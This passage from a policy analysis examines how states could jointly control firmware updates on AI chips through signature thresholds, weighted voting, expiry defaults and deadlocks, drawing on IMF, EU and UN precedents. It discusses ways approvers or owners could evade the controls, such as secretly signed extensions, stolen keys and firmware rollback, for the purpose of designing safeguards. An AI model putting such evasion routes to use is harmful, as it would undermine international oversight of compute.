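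The effect on speed could be large. If each state decides independently and has a 90 percent chance of signing a sound update, making all twenty small states full approvers alongside the five major ones would give the update a 7 percent chance of unanimous approval. With the shared key, the chance would be 59 percent, almost the same as with the five major approvers alone.

The bloc would have to choose its own voting rule, which might matter as much as the one on the chips. A large state could get the bloc's signature by winning over fourteen of its twenty members, some of them perhaps with small inducements. If the bloc were divided, it would produce no signature, and the chips would treat that as a refusal. The signature might also not show other approvers which members had agreed. The chips could instead store all twenty members' public keys and check for fourteen valid signatures, which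 would make each state's choice visible. But every chip would then need an update whenever the bloc's membership changed.

### Different rules for tightening and loosening

So far, each rule has required the same number of signatures whether an update makes the limits stricter or more lenient. States could instead set a different number for each.

Suppose three of five approvers can lower the compute limit, but all five must agree to raise it. This rule suits the governments that most fear AI. It also suits countries far behind the frontier, because a low limit barely constrains them and holds back their rivals. If approvers A, B and C lower the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP and later evidence shows that the danger was small, any one of them can keep the lower limit in place. D and E would foresee this and might refuse to join. Even a cautious government could hesitate to try a strict limit that it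 might never be able to undo.

If lowering the limit takes all five signatures and raising it takes only three, the rules favor countries with leading developers and large data centers. They can veto any new restriction but need only a bare majority to remove an existing one. A cautious state might make concessions for years to get a lower limit, then lose it in a single vote.

Over time, the limit would tend to drift in the direction that needs fewer signatures, because three governments need to agree only once to move it, while moving it back takes much wider agreement. Making the easier change temporary would reduce this drift. For example, three governments could tighten a rule for a month but would need five signatures to keep the change. Similarly, the Director-General in Scher and colleagues' draft can act alone to change thresholds for 30 days.

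A guarantee processor can apply such rules to simple parameters. A lower compute limit is stricter, and so is a longer wait for outside data. If one file lowers the compute limit but shortens the wait, the processor could apply the higher of the two signature requirements. It can't predict the effects of code changes, so these would need the same number of signatures whether they made the rules stricter or more lenient.

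Aarne and Petrie describe an extreme version called a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. States could create one by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect owners from new demands, such as having their chips report to an outside server. But owners could also refuse an update that fixed a flaw letting them break the existing rules.

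According to the paper, a ratchet might make sense after a serious AI accident, when governments agreed that the danger was real but not on its extent. New chips would block all work above a moderate FLOP threshold, and approvers would add exceptions for types of work they had found safe. Almost all the world's existing chips would lack these restrictions, so everyday computing could continue while the new chips went first to data centers running approved models. However, better algorithms might make work below the threshold dangerous, and a ratchet could not lower the threshold.

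Operating licenses can similarly favor continued use. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a license signed by any one of several major states, so chips would stop only if all of those states refused to sign. This would protect owners from political pressure, but it would also let a developer keep working with the support of only one of those governments.

### Proposals for jointly held keys

Several recent proposals would use cryptography to share control among states or other bodies, although they differ in what is controlled. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" set the ruleset. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), similarly suggests updating compliance rules on chips through a multilateral, cryptographically secure channel.

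*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through an AI chip to control whether it may run at all. According to Ansari, each block would check licenses independently and need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 percent of the area of an H100. As a later extension, the paper suggests requiring cryptographic consensus from several independent bodies before a chip may run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would instead have a central authority, such as a national regulator or treaty body, set FLOP quotas and issue the licenses. A single authority could act more quickly than several bodies that had to agree, but whoever controlled it would control the chips.

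Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most detailed scheme for sharing keys. It proposes a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its models and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt a model unless two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed. Any four could therefore block decryption.

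Leaders of all nine countries would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centers, half of which would be in the United States. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI. The switches would serve that purpose best if each leader could use them alone. Stopping the work would then take only one country, while unlocking a model would take six, and one leader could halt the whole project by mistake or to win an unrelated dispute. The scheme also relies on a group of mostly close allies and would invite China to join only as a non-founding member. Forethought presents it as unfinished work whose specifics are probably wrong.

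### A veto over frontier development

Unanimity has opposite effects depending on what the signatures are for. If all five approvers must sign a change to the rules, one refusal leaves the current rules in force, and developers can keep training up to the current limit. If all five must sign a license before chips may run, one refusal stops the chips. One refusal also stops the chips if the rules expire and need everyone's signature to continue.

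Aarne and Petrie consider whether this power to stop development might be desirable. Frontier AI could affect all of humanity and perhaps threaten its survival, so it may be reasonable to require every major stakeholder's consent before anyone builds more of it. A veto could also reduce the risk of war. A militarily strong country that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage while it still has one, and a lasting say over the technology would reduce that pressure.

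Aarne and Petrie would separate the chips used for research and development from those that run finished models, so that a veto would not shut down hospitals or power grids that depend on AI. The veto would apply to the research chips. The others could fall back on a baseline ruleset that kept existing services running but prevented research. Such a ruleset would be very hard to build into early devices. The two uses also overlap, because developers use finished models to write training examples for new ones.

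The countries with the most advanced AI have the strongest reason to object. Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would refuse to accept an indefinite ban on their frontier research, even if their other chips kept working. An agreement without those states would not cover most of the development it was meant to control.

A government with a veto could also withhold consent until it received money, technology or a concession on some other matter. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage if countries used it to demand a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety measures. But the signature rule would not restrict approvers to those demands.

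The case for a veto is weakest if one approver has secretly freed its own chips from the rules, because that approver could refuse consent and so stop its rivals' research while continuing its own.

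## Equal votes and weighted votes

Under the k-of-n rules described so far, each approver has one vote, however many AI chips its country has. States could instead give some approvers more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie mention this possibility but don't suggest numbers, so most of the evidence on how it might work comes from organizations that have nothing to do with chips.

### The case for one state, one vote

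An update to the ruleset can stop computers in every member state. International law treats those states as equally sovereign, and a government could reasonably object to having a tenth as much say as its neighbor over what its own data centers may do. A serious AI accident could also harm people in countries that have no AI chips at all.

Equal votes may attract more members, which matters because AI chips are easy to ship and smugglers could build a hidden data center in any country outside the agreement. A member government whose vote counts for almost nothing also has little reason to spend money searching warehouses for chips. Forethought's review of international organizations associates weighted voting with weaker compliance and a higher risk that powerful members exploit the others. Equal votes are also simple, since nobody has to agree on a measure for weighting votes, audit it or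 keep it up to date.

However, powerful states have tended to accept equal votes when losing a vote would do them little harm. According to Forethought, they expected to lose votes in the United Nations General Assembly, so they made sure that its resolutions would not bind them. Western powers joined the postwar trade agreement GATT, which also had equal votes, because it was mostly a place to negotiate and members could easily leave. Locked chips lack both safeguards, because an update binds everyone within months and a state can leave only by replacing its hardware.

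### The case for weighted votes

Suppose 100 states join and any 80 of them can pass an update. If only 20 have large data centers, the other 80 could ban all frontier training without giving up anything. The 20 would foresee this and stay out, and an agreement without them would cover hardly any of the world's AI chips. Extra votes would give the 20 a reason to join.

Weighted votes can also bring the formal rules closer to what each state could do on its own. The best example in Forethought's review is Intelsat, an organization founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control to get international backing. Without unanimity, 14 kinds of key decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For a few subjects, such as budgets and launches, the extra share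 fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block a decision forever. A country with a clear lead in AI might accept a similar bargain.

Smaller states sometimes accept weighted votes too. Britain joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3 percent of the votes, and the Netherlands with about 1 percent. Forethought concedes that states may tolerate weighted votes only in organizations that lend money or collect large contributions.

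Weighting votes by AI capacity gives the most votes to the states whose developers the rules are supposed to restrain. If one state has 40 percent of the votes and updates need a two-thirds majority, no new limit can pass without its consent.

### What the weights could measure

If votes were weighted by installed compute (the total computing power of a country's AI chips), the United States would gain the most, with China some way behind. The guarantee processors could help count the chips, because each can sign a statement of its own identity. Weighting votes this way would also give governments a reason to declare their chips. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state might claim to have lost some chips and then run them in secret, but under this rule it would lose votes by making that claim.

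But a government could inflate its total by keeping obsolete chips plugged in, or by claiming foreign-owned chips on its territory. Governments would also argue over the unit, because a chip that works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers would earn twice as many votes if speed were measured in 8-bit operations. Worst of all, every new data center would earn votes, so an agreement meant to slow a race would reward the states that built fastest.

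Chip production is harder to assign to one country. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and the work depends on Dutch machines and largely on Korean memory. Votes for design would favor the United States, while votes for manufacturing would favor Taiwan, whose disputed status would create another problem. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that Taiwan belongs to neither the International Monetary Fund nor the World Bank, and that the Asian Development Bank lists it as "Taipei, China" over its objections. If Beijing claimed the votes for Taiwan's factories, the agreement might fail at the start. Governments could also manipulate the measure by subsidizing whichever stage of production earned votes, or by moving final assembly across a border.

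Financial contributions are easy to measure, but weighting votes by them favors rich states and any others willing to pay. The sums would be small compared with the stakes. If a secretariat had a budget of $400 million and one government added $100 million, that government would hold a fifth of the votes for less than the cost of one large AI data center. The members could set a maximum contribution, but negotiating it would amount to negotiating shares of votes. According to the Congressional Research Service, China has readily given more to the international financial institutions where they allow it, which is mainly where extra money brings little or no formal voting power.

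Weighting votes by population would favor India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people. A state can exaggerate its census, but not by enough to change much. There is a good democratic argument for this weighting, since it counts the people AI may affect, but it would give few votes to Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea, whose companies supply the industry. The Council of the European Union uses population as only half of its test. Most laws the European Commission proposes need support from 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's people. At least four states must vote against a law to block it, so the three largest can't do so by themselves.

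### A share of votes is not a share of power

Suppose three blocs have 45, 35 and 20 votes, and an update needs 51. Any two blocs can pass it, and none can pass it alone. The bloc with 20 votes is therefore as useful to a partner as the bloc with 45.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures each voter's power to affect the outcome. The calculation covers every combination of voters that has enough votes to win. A voter is critical to a combination if the combination would lose without that voter. A voter's index is the number of times it is critical, divided by the sum of that number for all voters.

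With 51 votes required, the four winning combinations are the three pairs of blocs and all three blocs together. Each bloc is critical in the two pairs that include it. No bloc is critical in the group of three, because any two would be enough. Each bloc accounts for two of the six times a bloc is critical, so it has one-third of the power.

If the requirement rises to 66, the blocs with 45 and 35 votes can still win together, but the blocs with 45 and 20 fall one vote short. The smallest bloc now has no power despite holding a fifth of the votes. It is never critical, because adding its votes never turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

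| Votes required | Who can pass an update | Power of the 45-vote bloc | Power of the 35-vote bloc | Power of the 20-vote bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–55 | Any two blocs | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 56–65 | The largest bloc and either of the others | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 66–80 | The two larger blocs | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 81–100 | Only all three together | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The voting weights in ITER, the fusion project, give an even more lopsided result. According to Forethought, the EU has 45.6 percent of the votes and the other six members have 9.1 percent each. If a simple majority decided, the EU would need only one partner, while the others could win without it only if all six agreed. The EU would be critical in 62 combinations and each of the others in two, which would give the EU 84 percent of the power. However, the seven members have equal power on decisions that require unanimity.

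The index measures only relative power, so it is the same in the first and last rows of the table, although updates pass far less often under unanimity. It also treats all combinations as equally likely. If the two larger blocs were the United States and China and never voted together, nothing could pass with a required majority of 66. At 65, the small bloc could pass updates with the largest one, which would make it a very valuable ally. Negotiators who agreed on the weights first could therefore undo much of that agreement when they later set the required majority.

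### The American veto in the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Each member has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and affects how many votes it has. According to the IMF, members split 5.502 percent of all votes equally, as basic votes, and each gets one more vote for every 100,000 units of its quota. In the early 2010s the United States had 421,961 votes and Tuvalu had 755, and nearly all of Tuvalu's were basic votes.

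*A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) puts the American share of IMF votes at 16.5 percent, Japan's at 6.14 percent and China's at 6.08 percent. The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists the decisions that need 85 percent of all votes, including changes to quotas and sales of gold. An amendment to the IMF's founding treaty needs the support of three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of the votes. The United States can block all of these because it has more than 15 percent of the votes, although no rule names it as the holder of a veto.

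Despite its veto, the United States still needs another 68.5 percent of the votes to pass a change. Smaller members can also block a change by voting together, and Japan and China would need just under three more percentage points to do so. Some decisions, including the suspension of a member's voting rights, need only 70 percent, so the United States cannot block them alone.

### Whether the weights kept up

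The IMF's treaty requires a general review of quotas at least every five years. A formula guides the reviews, but the members negotiate the actual shares. According to the IMF, the formula gives a weight of 50 percent to the size of a country's economy, 30 percent to its openness to trade and finance, 15 percent to the variability of its income from abroad, and 5 percent to its reserves. It then slightly reduces the differences between members.

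Those shares have changed much more slowly than countries' shares of the world economy. According to the Congressional Research Service, China's part of global output grew from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that if members applied the current formula strictly to all quotas, China's share of the votes would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent, while the American share would fall to 13.99 percent and the United States would lose its veto. Changing quotas takes 85 percent of the votes, so the United States can block that change. Colodenco and colleagues quote the economist Nogueira Batista as saying that the veto is used to protect itself in this way.

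The United States has accepted smaller losses. An IMF table from November 2010 shows its share falling from 17.02 to 16.48 percent over two rounds of reform, which left it safely above 15 percent. Governments agreed on the second round in December 2010, but the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* explains that it could not take effect without American approval. Congress gave that approval five years later. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) records that members with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted the reform by January 2016.

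The latest review, concluded in December 2023, would raise every quota by 50 percent, which would leave each member's share unchanged. This increase has also stalled. It needs the consent of members with 85 percent of the quotas, and the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) reported that members with 72.78 percent had consented by the end of October 2025. The United States, with about 17 percent, was not among them. A year later its Treasury Secretary was still seeking approval from Congress, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

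Besides American resistance, another obstacle is that the countries that want reform disagree about what it should be. The formula would also reduce the shares of many of the poorest countries, because their economies have grown slowly. More basic votes would help most of them but would reduce China's share. Countries also disagree about how to measure the size of an economy. TRT World's *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms* reports that Brazil, China, India and their partners want a formula that takes account of purchasing power, which makes poorer economies look larger. In April 2026 the IMF (2026) published principles for a new formula, which call for shares that better reflect members' places in the world economy, but also for "avoiding excessive change" in any single review.

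Members that are unhappy with outdated voting weights can create their own institutions. The Congressional Research Service reports that China's frustration with its voting share is widely thought to have contributed to its creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 percent of the votes. In a chip agreement, a dissatisfied state could similarly start producing chips with its own list of approvers.

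Intelsat's voting weights were more flexible because its permanent rules, in force from 1973, tied each member's votes to its use of the satellites. Shares could therefore change without a new political bargain each time. But the members capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the United States used the satellites. A formula could tie votes on chip rules to installed compute in the same way, although negotiators would probably insist on similar caps.

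### Two majorities and four chambers

A treaty can combine equal and weighted votes, as the Global Environment Facility does. The Facility pays for environmental projects in developing countries. Its Council tries to reach consensus, but any member can call for a formal vote if that fails. Under the Facility's founding Instrument, a decision then needs support from 60 percent of participating countries and from countries that have given 60 percent of all contributions. A few large donors can therefore block a decision, as can a large group of countries that have given almost nothing. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a similar rule that requires support from both developed and developing countries.

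For chips, an update might need approval from 60 percent of states, which together hold 60 percent of installed compute. This would prevent poor countries from imposing limits on data center owners, and the owners from writing rules for everyone else. It would also make every update harder to pass, since either group could block a repair that the other wanted.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the floor of the high seas, divides its 36-member Council into four chambers. Under the 1994 agreement that governs its voting, four large consumers of the minerals found there form one chamber, four of the largest investors in seabed mining form another, and four major exporters of the minerals form a third. Developing countries in the remaining 24 seats form the fourth. When consensus fails, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the members voting. A majority in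 any chamber can block it, so three of the four investor states can stop a decision that the other 33 members support.

The chambers that make new rules hard to pass also make mining applications hard to reject. Once the Authority's technical commission has recommended an application, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If two of the four investor states do not vote to reject it, it is approved.

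Chambers could suit AI chips because the main interests are easy to name. Chip-producing states, states with large data centers and states with neither could each have a chamber, though membership would need regular revision. The Seabed Authority selects its consumer states using figures from the previous five years, but it also reserves a seat for the state that had the largest economy when the underlying convention took effect in 1994, if that state wants it. That state was the United States, which has never joined. Forethought attributes its absence to the lack of weighted votes. That can't be the whole explanation, since the American government signed the 1994 agreement, which already included the chambers, and the Senate never consented to it.

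### Weights in the signature check

A guarantee processor could apply weighted votes with a small change to Petrie and Aarne's program, which adds one to a count for each valid signature. The new version would store each approver's number of votes beside its public key and add that number instead of one. If three blocs had 45, 35 and 20 votes and an update needed 66, signatures from the first and third would total 65 votes, and the processor would reject the file.

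For a double majority, the program would count approvers and votes separately and accept the update only if both totals were high enough. For chambers, it would store a label beside each key and keep a separate count for each label.

The Seabed Authority's rule would need some adjustment because its Council counts votes against a decision, while a guarantee processor counts only signatures in favor. Approvers could also sign objections, but a chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could withhold them. The chip would instead have to require signatures in favor from at least half of each chamber, so a member's absence would count as a vote against.

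Weights also make some keys more valuable to thieves. Whoever stole the private key of the bloc with 45 votes would have more than two-thirds of the 66 votes needed. Designers could reduce this danger by giving that bloc 45 separate keys with one vote each, if the bloc stored them in different places.

### Weights that go stale

If manufacturers wrote the weights into a chip's permanent memory, nobody could change them without replacing the chip. Suppose chips made in 2030 give three blocs 45, 35 and 20 votes, and chips made in 2033 give them 40, 30 and 30 to reflect new data centers. Both generations require 66 votes to accept an update. An update signed by the first and third blocs has 70 votes on the newer chips and 65 on the older ones. The newer chips would accept it and the older ones would reject it, even inside the same data center.

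Shares of compute could change faster than shares of the world economy have. If a country starts with 20 percent of all installed compute and doubles its stock every year, while the rest of the world doubles its stock every two years, the country will have half the total after four years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an AI chip remains useful for frontier work for about that long.

The weights could instead be part of the ruleset, so that approvers could change them with a signed update. But the chips would count votes on the new weights using the old weights, so any state with enough votes to block the change could protect its position, as the United States has done in the IMF.

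Another option is to keep the weights off the chips. With a threshold signature scheme like the one suggested for blocs of small states, each approver would hold shares of a single private key in proportion to its votes. Cryptographers know how to issue new shares of an existing key in different proportions, so the approvers could change the weights without updating any chips. They would have to destroy their old shares, because enough of those shares could still produce a valid signature under the previous weights, and it would be very difficult to prove that a government had kept no copies.

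Negotiators could also give the weights an expiry date. If the approvers had not signed new weights by then, the chips would switch to equal votes. A state with more votes than its current share of compute justified would risk losing its whole advantage by blocking a revision, although it might refuse to join on those terms.

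## What happens when no update is agreed

An expiry date can apply to the whole ruleset as well as to voting weights. In the basic design of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each update states its own lifetime, for example three months, which a clock inside the device measures. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the chip locks down. This is meant to make owners install new rules, but the chip also locks down if the approvers haven't agreed on any.

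### Why installation can't be voluntary

Owners will gladly install an update that lets them do more. A stricter update limits what they can do and mostly benefits other people, so each owner would prefer to be the last to install it. If the limit falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, the last developer on the old version can use ten times as much computation for a model as its rivals.

Governments could ask owners to attest to the version their chips run and punish those who don't update. But Aarne and Petrie point out that without rollback protection, an owner could attest to the new version and then secretly reinstall the old one. Even with this protection, a state can gain by waiting until its rivals have updated and can't go back. Aarne and Petrie consider voluntary installation sufficient only where chips just report on their use.

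Approvers can force chips to adopt an update by giving each version a limited lifetime or by setting a minimum version in operating licenses. A chip on version 7 stops when version 7 expires or when its next license requires version 8. If version 8 doesn't exist yet, they can keep issuing licenses that allow version 7, as long as enough approvers sign. With lifetimes alone, they have to sign a new file, even if only the expiry date changes.

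How long a chip can stay on the old rules also depends on what it counts. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a license might cover a fixed amount of either clock time or FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a FLOP budget. Owners can make a FLOP budget last longer by using the chip less. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use up 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days of constant work, but at half that pace it could stay on the old rules for 180 days. A secure clock avoids this problem, but Petrie and Aarne see the same risk with a counter of processor cycles and suggest that owners report their usage.

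*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design that makes permission harder to store. Each security block on the chip generates a random number, and a license works only for that number. The block's allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip powers on. If approvers stopped issuing licenses during a dispute, a power cut would stop some chips before their allowance ran out.

### Short and long lifetimes

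Petrie and colleagues would let later updates change the firmware's lifetime. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about one month for the first versions, so that owners install bug fixes quickly, and longer lifetimes once the firmware is stable. If AI began to develop so fast that the rules needed frequent changes, the approvers could shorten the lifetimes again.

Short lifetimes create work for operators, who have to test every version and load it onto thousands of chips. For sites without an internet connection, Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licenses through data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, so a license can enter the site without any data leaking out.

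Short lifetimes also force the approvers to agree more often, and each renewal gives them another opportunity to disagree. If 2 percent of renewals failed, to take an invented figure, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 2 percent with yearly renewal, 8 percent with renewal every three months and 22 percent with monthly renewal. Governments that renewed the rules every month might become better at it, which would lower the last figure.

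A good reason to start with short lifetimes is that the approvers can't shorten the lifetime of a file they have already signed. If they give version 7 a year and find a dangerous flaw in the second month, they can sign a repair at once, but an owner who wants to exploit the flaw can keep version 7 for another ten months unless the chip also needs a license.

### A deadlock, week by week

Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, must all sign every update. Version 7 allows training up to 10²⁶ FLOP and expires after 13 weeks.

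- Week 1: Owners install version 7.
- Week 4: A and B circulate version 8, which lowers the limit to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and repairs a fault in the counter.
- Week 6: A and B sign. C has no objection to the text but will sign only if A lifts an export ban on chip-making machines.
- Week 8: A refuses and offers to drop the lower limit and renew version 7 for another 13 weeks. C won't sign that either, because a renewal would remove the pressure on A.
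- Week 9: Developers stop starting training runs that would take more than four weeks.
- Week 11: Operators need two weeks to test and install a new version, so they want a decision now. Companies that depend on AI services press A's government to settle.
- Week 12: A offers to lift half of the ban. C depends less on AI and waits.
- Week 13: Either A gives in and operators install version 8 in a hurry, or the chips in all three blocs lock down.

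Bloc A could withdraw from the treaty, but its chips would still require three signatures. A lockdown could also occur if all three blocs agreed but the chip's manufacturer refused to supply the new firmware.

C can hold out because a lockdown would hurt A more. If each week of lockdown cost A $5 billion and C $500 million, A would gain from any concession that cost less than $5 billion and spared it a week of lockdown. If the losses were reversed, C's threat to hold out would be hard to believe. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips would lose nothing, so its threat would be the most credible.

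An earlier deadline for signing would give more warning of a refusal. Petrie and colleagues suggest this for binding commitments, which each party would promise to renew some time before they lapse. C could still refuse, but if new versions were due in week 6, everyone would have seven weeks to prepare.

### Six-month deadlines in the European Union

The European Union's sanctions on Russia show how a government can use a recurring deadline to seek concessions. The two main sets of sanctions each lapse unless all 27 member states renew them every six months. RFE/RL's *EU Sanctions Deadlock?* (2025) reports that Hungary threatened to block the renewal of the economic sanctions in January 2025 because it wanted Russian gas to flow through Ukraine again. It didn't get that, but it won a commitment that the European Commission would discuss energy supplies with Ukraine, Hungary and Slovakia.

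The other set, which imposed asset freezes and travel bans on more than 2,400 people and companies, was due to expire on 15 March. According to Eunews (2025), Hungary demanded the removal of nine names. At the last possible meeting, a day before the deadline, it settled for the removal of four living people and three who had recently died.

Hungary's refusal probably won it only three of the removals, so the concession was smaller than it looks. RFE/RL had seen an offer from 7 March in which the Council of Ministers already proposed to remove the three dead men and Vladimir Rashevsky, a businessman who had won a court case over an earlier listing. The Moscow Times' *EU Extends Sanctions Against Russia Following Delay From Hungary* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Rashevsky was removed because the case against him was weak, not because of pressure from Hungary.

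A country whose approval is needed to change chip rules might win more than Hungary did. European officials were considering national sanctions as a substitute for the EU's, although some member states lacked the necessary laws and listed people could still have entered through Hungary or Slovakia. Chips that have locked down have no substitute. But C would have more to lose by refusing, because its own chips would stop too, whereas Hungary would have lost little if the sanctions had lapsed. The Hungarian case is better evidence that repeated deadlines invite repeated demands than of how much an approver could win. According to RFE/RL, Hungary used almost every renewal, a routine diplomats in Brussels call the "EU sanctions dance", to try to get people off the list.

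### Letting some approvers extend the old rules

If the approvers fail to agree on an update, a chip needs a signed message saying that it may continue under the old rules. The chip's owner controls what reaches it, so when no update arrives, the chip can't distinguish a deadlock among the approvers from an owner withholding the file. If it kept running in both cases, installing updates would be voluntary again.

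Aarne and Petrie propose that a fraction of the approvers could sign such an extension, even if new rules need everyone's signature. Let e be the number of the n approvers who must sign an extension. If e were two in the example above, A and B could extend version 7 in week 8, and C would have much less to bargain with. The extension would only prolong rules that C had already signed. But it wouldn't repair the faulty counter, because a repair changes the code and needs all three signatures.

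A license that still accepts version 7 has the same effect as an extension, so in that case, e is the number of signatures a license needs.

If e is too low, a few approvers can cheat. Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which all the approvers sign a stricter version 8 in response to new evidence of danger. Some of them then secretly sign an extension of version 7 and use it in some of their own data centers. The chips there cannot detect that version 8 exists.

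If an extension needs approval from e of n approvers, then n − e + 1 refusals can block it, and e colluders can secretly grant one. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so if a treaty raises e by one, a secret extension takes one more colluder, but blocking an honest one takes one fewer refusal.

| Approvers (n) | Signatures needed to extend (e) | Refusals that block an extension | Colluders needed for a secret extension | Smallest overlap between two groups of e signers |
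|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

When one signature is enough, approvers can block an extension only if they all refuse, but any approver can exempt its own chips from a stricter rule. Aarne and Petrie point out that when a majority of three approvers must sign, two could refuse together and make demands of the third. The same two could also sign a secret extension.

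With five approvers and e set at three, either kind of abuse requires three approvers. Only a longer list of approvers can raise that number for both kinds at once, and a longer list makes it harder to agree on new rules. The protection is also weaker if three of the five are close allies who act together.

A treaty could limit each extension to four weeks. Colluders would then have to sign a new secret extension every month, and each one could leak. But approvers who wanted to block honest extensions would also get a new chance every month.

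### Two valid files for the same period

A secret extension leaves two conflicting files in force, both with valid signatures. The last column of the table shows the minimum number of approvers who must have signed both. Two extensions need 2e signatures in total, but there are only n approvers, so at least 2e − n of them must have signed twice. With five approvers and e set at four, that is at least three people. With e set at two, A and B could extend version 7 for a month while D and E extended it for a year, and nobody would have signed both files.

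If new rules need unanimity, everyone who secretly extends the old version has also signed the new one. Anyone who obtained both files could prove this from the signatures, but only the colluders see the file that extends the old version.

Aarne and Petrie suggest combining attestation with rollback protection as a partial remedy. They admit that a state could still run version 7 on chips it claimed to have lost in transit.

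Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor. The processor would put a serial number or time stamp in every file it signed, keep a record, and refuse to sign a second file that conflicted with the first. They leave the details to further research.

The serial numbers could help other approvers notice a secret signature. If a government has published files 41 and 43, the others can ask to see file 42. A government could still hide its most recent file, because no gap would appear until its next public signature.

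This protection fails if a copy of the key exists outside the device. A thief who copied e keys could extend the old rules too, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists forged licenses as a major enforcement risk. But if updates needed unanimity and a government's only signing device broke, nobody could change the rules on any chip. Governments would therefore want a spare, and the two devices would have to share one sequence of numbers so that they couldn't each sign a different file 42.

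### Who gains from each default

If chips lock down on expiry, the approvers who would lose least from a lockdown gain a stronger bargaining position. These include countries with few AI chips, countries with a stock of unrestricted chips, and governments that want AI development to stop anyway. Countries whose companies and hospitals rely on AI have the weakest position.

If the old rules continue when no update is agreed, the states that prefer them have the advantage. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, those might be the states with leading developers, which could keep extending version 7 without discussing a lower limit. If the limit were already very low, the most cautious states could avoid discussing a higher one in the same way.

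A 2024 dispute in the United Nations Security Council involved both of these defaults. The Council's sanctions on North Korea stay in force until it votes to end them. But the Council renewed the mandate of the expert panel that monitored them for only one year each March, according to Radio Free Asia's *Russia’s veto on North Korea sanctions watchdog sparks international criticism* (2024). PBS's *Russian veto effectively ends the UN panel that monitors North Korea* reports that 13 of the 15 members voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia voted against. The veto did not affect the sanctions. *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024) records that the panel stopped work on 30 April.

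Russia could end the monitoring alone because the mandate had an expiry date. Ending the sanctions would have required a new resolution, which the United States could have vetoed. According to TRT World's *US, S Korea slam Russia for using veto*, Russia had called for the Council to review the sanctions themselves every year, which would have given it a regular chance to argue for relaxing them. Western governments accused Russia of trying to avoid scrutiny of its own arms purchases from North Korea. *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that the United States said it would find another way to investigate violations.

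A state that was breaking the limits in a chip agreement would have a reason to let monitoring lapse. Approvers could make this harder by giving the monitoring and the limits the same expiry date, so that neither could end without the other.

The EU has since reversed the default for part of its sanctions. The freeze on the Russian central bank's assets used to end unless all 27 governments renewed it every six months (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). On 12 December 2025 the Council of the EU replaced it with a freeze that continues until a qualified majority votes to end it. To avoid a veto, the Council used a treaty article that is meant for economic crises and allows majority votes. Hungary's prime minister called the step unlawful, and four other governments reportedly put on record that it should not set a precedent. Kreilinger warns that a court could annul the decision and that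 its opponents might respond by vetoing other measures.

The EU could change the default because its treaties offered another legal route, but a guarantee processor accepts only the signatures its stored rules require. If those rules require unanimity, the government that benefits from the deadline would have to sign any change to the default. The approvers therefore have to agree on the default before the chips go into service.

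A baseline ruleset would reduce the losses from failing to agree on an update. Aarne and Petrie think a separate way to extend the old rules might be unnecessary if expired chips could still do most work other than AI research and development. In the earlier example, a week without an agreement might cost A $1 billion instead of $5 billion, so C could demand correspondingly less. States that mainly run finished models would gain bargaining power over those with frontier developers, because research would stop first.

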